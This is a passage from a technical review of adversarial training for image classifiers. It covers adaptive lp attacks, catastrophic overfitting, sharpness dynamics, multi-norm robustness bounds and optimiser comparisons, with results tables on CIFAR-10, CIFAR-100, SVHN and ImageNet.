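√(n/d)·(1 + (q − 1)ΔH).

The first factor is the cosine for ℓ∞, and ΔH, the entropy gap, is another measure of how uneven the gradient is. If ρ_i = |g_i|/‖g‖_1 is coordinate i's share of the gradient, then

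ΔH = Σ_i (ρ_i − 1/d) ln ρ_i.

It is zero when all shares are equal. Setting the approximate cosine equal to a target τ and solving for q gives the rule

q = 1 + (τ√(d/n) − 1)/ΔH.

The target is τ = cos((1 − β)θ), where θ is the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes and β is the fraction by which the method is meant to reduce that angle. In the experiments, β was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

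For g = (4, −3, 1), the angle θ is 25 degrees and the entropy gap ΔH is 0.28. With β = 0.1, the rule gives q = 1.07 and p = 15, and the actual angle falls to 22.7 degrees, close to the target of 22.6. In high dimensions, a gradient whose entries resemble Gaussian noise has θ = 37 degrees and ΔH = 0.69. With β = 0.01, the rule gives p ≈ 140, so the attack is almost an ℓ∞ attack. If θ were 60 degrees with the same ΔH, p would fall to about 39.

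The next table gives accuracy under 50-step ℓ∞ PGD with ten restarts. N-FGSM is a variant of RS-FGSM with more noise. GradAlign penalises differences between the input gradients at nearby points, which keeps the loss closer to linear.

| Dataset and radius | Adaptive ℓp-FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 37.2% | 0.0% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
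| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.4% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 56.7% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |

The adaptive method scored 19.8% on ImageNet at 6/255, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM and 0.1% for plain FGSM. It never collapsed in 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16/255, although its robustness declined slowly towards the end.

The advantage was smaller under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method led N-FGSM by 42.4% to 41.7% at 8/255 and by 25.9% to 22.5% at 16/255. The AutoAttack and PGD figures seem to come from different training runs, because RS-FGSM scored 35.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 0.0% under PGD. That inconsistency also shows how unpredictable RS-FGSM is near the radius where it starts to fail. The experiments are good evidence that adapting p can prevent the collapse, but weaker evidence that it works much better than adding noise.

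### Training against ℓ1 attacks

ℓ1 training is also fragile, so the risk of collapse does not simply rise with p. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against ℓ1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that ℓ1 training is more likely to suffer catastrophic overfitting than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training. They trace the problem to attacks that change only the coordinates with the largest gradients. Their alternative, Fast-EG-ℓ1, bases its steps on Euclidean geometry and was the most stable of the methods they compared that used similar amounts of computation. The worst-case one-step perturbation can jump abruptly at both p = 1 and p = ∞, so training may plausibly be least stable at these extremes, although researchers attribute the instability to different mechanisms in the two cases.

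This failure may have gone unnoticed in some published results. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks reached 89.8% accuracy under ℓ1 attack but 0.0% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* reports 53.1% under ℓ1, 59.2% under ℓ2 and 17.1% under ℓ∞ for the same architecture and nearly the same radii.

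The first set of results probably does not measure true robustness. The ℓ1 ball of radius 12 contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.22, so if the results did measure it, accuracy would have to fall from at least 89.8% to zero between ℓ2 radii of 0.22 and 0.5. On CIFAR-100, Xiao and colleagues report that an ℓ1-trained network has 73.4% accuracy under attack and only 71.0% on clean images. This is impossible on the same set of images, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Their ℓ1 attack was probably too weak. The Muon paper used the stronger ℓ1-APGD.

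Even with ℓ1-APGD, results varied with the optimiser. After ℓ1 training, ViT-L, a vision transformer with 303 million parameters, reached 18.6% accuracy under ℓ1 attack with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 39.8% with Muon. Both figures come from the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ accuracy, which may not be the best for ℓ1.

### Curvature during adversarial training

Adversarial training also changes how the curvature of the loss evolves. For gradient descent, the relevant measure is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. On the one-dimensional loss λw²/2, the sharpness is λ and each step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so the iterates diverge if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

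In ordinary full-batch training, the sharpness of a neural network usually rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Cohen and colleagues named this behaviour the edge of stability in 2021. While it lasts, the loss no longer falls at every step, but it still falls over longer periods.

Feng and Paudice repeated these experiments with adversarial training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. The ℓ∞ radii were 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, and the ℓ2 radii were 28/255, 70/255 and 112/255. They ran one-step attacks and PGD.

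Under both norms, sharpness first rose, as in ordinary training, then oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below 2/η. The same pattern appeared on SVHN and with 600 or 800 training images. Adversarial training changes the inputs at every step, but that alone doesn't explain the decline. When Feng and Paudice replaced the attacks with small random changes, redrawn at every step, sharpness behaved much as it does in ordinary training.

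A model with two weights, x and y, shows one way an adversary can lower sharpness. The model predicts y(x + z) for an input z, and the only training example is z = 0 with target 0. The loss is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. Without an attack, every point with xy = 0 is a minimum. From suitable starting weights, gradient descent ends at a point with x = 0 and a large y, where the sharpness y² is close to 2/η.

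An adversary who can change z by up to c raises the largest error to (|x| + c)|y|. This error is zero only if y = 0, so the points with large y are no longer minima. Gradient descent shrinks y to zero, and the sharpness at the remaining minima is (|x| + c)². Feng and Paudice prove that, for small enough steps, the trajectory ends with a sharpness of order η + c², assuming it never lands exactly on a kink.

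In these experiments, the adversarial loss fell over longer periods but kept oscillating as sharpness declined, so the decline doesn't show that adversarial training converges more smoothly than ordinary training. If the loss were a fixed smooth function, a sharpness below 2/η throughout each step would make the loss fall at every step. But the sharpness measurement holds the altered inputs fixed, so it misses how the attack changes when the weights change.

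That response can dominate. In Cevher's example, the worst case of wδ is |w|. With δ held fixed, wδ is linear in w and has zero sharpness, yet gradient descent on |w| with a constant step can bounce around w = 0 forever. Low sharpness therefore doesn't prove convergence, either here or in the linear problems where Feng and Paudice show that the loss can rise infinitely often. The small training set and radii also limit what the experiments can show about full-scale training, and the measurements don't cover robustness on new images.

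### Does robustness carry over to other norms?

A high score under one norm is weak evidence of accuracy under another. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 score in April 2026 was 73.71%, for ℓ∞ attacks. For ℓ2 attacks, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reported 84.86% at a radius of 128/255 (about 0.5, the usual choice).

The next table shows this for PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, trained with SGD. The figures come from *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, which uses the standard radii. Union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network withstands the attacks in all three norms.

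| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| ℓ2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| ℓ1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone gave the network almost no robustness to ℓ1 attacks. How much robustness carries over also depends on the architecture. After ℓ∞ training, ViT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, reached only 31.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but 32.6% under ℓ1 attack.

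The network in the last row trained on either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks in each batch. Although it never trained on ℓ2 attacks, its ℓ2 accuracy came within a point of the ℓ2-trained network's. It lost only about one point under ℓ1 and five under ℓ∞ compared with the networks trained solely on those attacks.

### The convex hull of two balls

For a linear classifier, robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks guarantees robustness to every norm in between. Croce and Hein derived the exact radius in *Provable Robustness against All Adversarial ℓp-Perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019). The classifier gives the right label on one side of a flat boundary. That side is convex, so if it contains the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, it also contains their convex hull, which includes every line segment from one ball to the other.

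Let s be the signed score of an unaltered input, ε_1 the ℓ1 radius and ε_∞ the ℓ∞ radius. The two guarantees require

ε_1‖w‖_∞ ≤ s and ε_∞‖w‖_1 ≤ s.

They limit each weight to s/ε_1 in size and the total size of the weights to s/ε_∞. The classifier withstands ℓp attacks up to radius s/‖w‖_q, so the least robust weights allowed are those that make ‖w‖_q as large as possible. This happens when as many weights as possible are at their limit. Write ε_1/ε_∞ as k + α, where k is a whole number and α is a fraction below 1. Then k weights have size s/ε_1, one has size αs/ε_1 and the rest are zero. The guaranteed radius is therefore

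ε_1/(k + α^q)^(1/q).

The formula applies when neither ball contains the other. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the ratio is 382.5, so k = 382 and α = 0.5. The ℓ2 radius is then 12/√(382 + 0.5²), or about 0.61.

Robustness in the two balls alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.22, much smaller than the radius guaranteed by their convex hull. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that leaves both balls changes one coordinate by 8/255 and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the other 3,071.

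| p | Guaranteed by the two balls alone | Guaranteed by their convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The convex hull almost triples the ℓ2 radius, raising it above the customary 0.5. This is consistent with the high ℓ2 accuracy of the network trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, but the theorem does not prove that result because it requires a guarantee on the entire ℓ1 ball, including changes of up to 12 in a single colour value. Experiments test only the part of the ball that keeps pixel values in range.

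A deep network may also make mistakes in the convex hull of the two balls even if it classifies every point in both balls correctly. In two dimensions, with ε_1 = 1.5 and ε_∞ = 1, the change (1.25, 0.5) lies outside both balls but halfway between (1.5, 0), which is in the ℓ1 ball, and (1, 1), which is in the ℓ∞ ball. A network with a curved boundary could make a mistake there. The theorem extends to ReLU networks if the flat boundaries of the linear region around an input, and the decision boundary inside that region, lie outside both balls. Croce and Hein turned this condition into a training penalty that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training inputs in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

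### When robustness to two norms conflicts

Sometimes no classifier can withstand both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh constructed an example in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). In it, one strong feature usually equals the label, y = ±1, and is −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless, but with d = 3,072 and η = 0.036, the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

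An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 2η can move the average of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. An ℓ1 adversary with a radius of 2 can reverse the strong feature. The ℓ∞ attack on a positive example produces a strong feature typical of the positive class and weak features typical of the negative class. The ℓ1 attack on a negative example produces the same distribution. Because the two examples have opposite labels, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%.

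Real images can be more favourable than this. In the PreActResNet-18 results, average accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks after combined training was 46.5%, only about three points below the average of the two specialised networks. A trade-off between attacks remains in practice, and it depends partly on how training combines them.

### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of combining attacks. MAX runs an attack in each norm and trains on the altered input with the highest loss. AVG trains on the altered inputs from all the attacks and averages their losses. In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which runs a single attack. At every iteration, it takes a candidate step in each of the three norms, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

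Xiao and colleagues studied multi-norm training with uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model's loss can change if one training example is replaced. A stable algorithm cannot fit individual examples too closely, so stability limits the expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. They assume that the loss is convex in the weights and strongly concave in the input. The robust loss for each norm then has a limit β_p on how fast its gradient changes, which is larger for norms in which the loss is less concave.

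Suppose training takes T steps of size η on N examples, and no gradient is longer than G. If η is at most the reciprocal of the average β_p, the generalisation gap for the AVG loss is at most

2G²Tη/N.

The optimisation error is at most D²/(2Tη) + ηG²/2, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the optimum. This bound has the same form as the one for linear classifiers. More training (larger T) reduces the first term but increases the generalisation bound.

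Giving each norm its own step size, up to 1/β_p, allows larger steps on average. For example, if the three values of β_p are 1, 1 and 10, a shared step can be at most 0.25, while separate steps can average 0.7. But unequal steps reweight the three losses, so training no longer minimises their unweighted average. This adds a bias term to the optimisation bound that further training does not remove.

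Xiao and colleagues give a finite limit on how fast the gradient of MAX's worst-case objective can change, but a maximum over several norms can have kinks, where the gradient jumps and no such limit holds. Take the two balls from the previous example and a loss of δ_1 + θδ_2. The best ℓ1 attack raises the loss by 1.5, and the best ℓ∞ attack raises it by 1 + θ. They tie at θ = 0.5, where the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from 0 to 1. Subtracting a small multiple of ‖δ‖_2² makes the loss strongly concave in δ but leaves a jump.

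Their practical method, ADT, sets each norm's step in inverse proportion to its current loss instead of estimating β_p directly, so an attack with half the loss gets twice the step. This amounts to lowering the sum of the logarithms of the three losses. The formula gives smaller steps to attacks that training has not yet handled well, although Xiao and colleagues say that the method adapts to those attacks.

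| Training on CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 52.6% | 64.7% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| MSD | 54.9% | 67.7% | 49.9% | 47.0% |
| AVG | 58.8% | 68.1% | 43.9% | 43.3% |
| ADT | 61.8% | 69.6% | 46.6% | 46.1% |

MSD did best on the union, which its objective targets, and ADT had the highest average over the three attacks. These figures probably overstate robustness, especially for ℓ1, because the evaluation used PGD-style attacks rather than AutoAttack.

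Test accuracy under attack also fluctuated from epoch to epoch for all the existing methods. Averaging the weights over the later part of training removed most of the fluctuation and raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The gain resembles the benefit of averaging in convex problems, although the guarantees for such problems do not apply to these networks.

### Changing the optimiser

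For linear classifiers, the geometry of the optimiser affects which robust classifier it approaches during training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* investigates whether this geometry also matters for deep networks. Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, starts from a decaying sum of past gradients, as SGD with momentum does. It then sets that matrix's non-zero singular values to 1, keeping its singular directions. Each update matrix therefore multiplies the length of any vector by at most the step size.

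The paper proves that this limits the weights as well. With weight decay λ, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the largest singular value of a weight matrix cannot exceed its starting value or about 1/λ, whichever is larger. The experiments used λ = 0.0005, so the limit is about 2,000 per layer. Multiplying the limits over all layers gives a bound on how much an attack of a given size can change the network's scores. Even for two layers, the guarantee for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require the correct class's score to exceed every other score by almost ten million. The paper presents the result as a structural property of the optimiser, not as a tight certificate.

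They also claim that Muon has a larger guaranteed decrease per step than SGD. Suppose the loss is smooth, H is the exact gradient matrix, r its rank, and B the limit on how fast the gradient changes. Muon's guaranteed decrease with step size η is

η‖H‖_* − Bη²r/2,

where ‖H‖_* is the sum of the singular values. The best η gives a decrease of ‖H‖_*²/(2Br). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ‖H‖_*² is at most r times the sum of the squared entries of H. Muon's best guarantee is therefore no larger than that of gradient descent with its own best step size. Any practical advantage must come from something this theorem doesn't capture.

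The experiments compared Muon with SGD and AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Some also included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training towards flatter regions by evaluating the gradient at nearby weights with a higher loss. The table shows union accuracy after training on both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, at the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ accuracy.

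| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.4% | 36.5% | 39.3% | |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5% | 34.7% | 39.2% | |
| ViT-B | 29.6% | 12.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| ViT-L | 32.5% | 11.2% | 28.2% | |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20.2% | 2.5% | 16.2% | |

Muon clearly beat SGD only on the largest convolutional network. SGD did better on both transformers and on ImageNet. Muon's lead over AdamW was large on the transformers but less than one point on WideResNet-34-10. SAM was the best of the four optimizers on that network and took about 12% longer than Muon in one comparison. The ImageNet test used only 2,000 images and little tuning, so it doesn't rule out better results with Muon at that scale.

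None of the optimisers reliably kept the robustness it had gained. When Muon trained WideResNet-34-20 on both attacks, accuracy under ℓ1 attack was 47.7% at the selected checkpoint but only 11.1% after the last epoch. Over the same period, clean accuracy rose from 76.4% to 86.5% and ℓ∞ accuracy fell by only about two points, so monitoring only those two measures would have missed most of the lost robustness.
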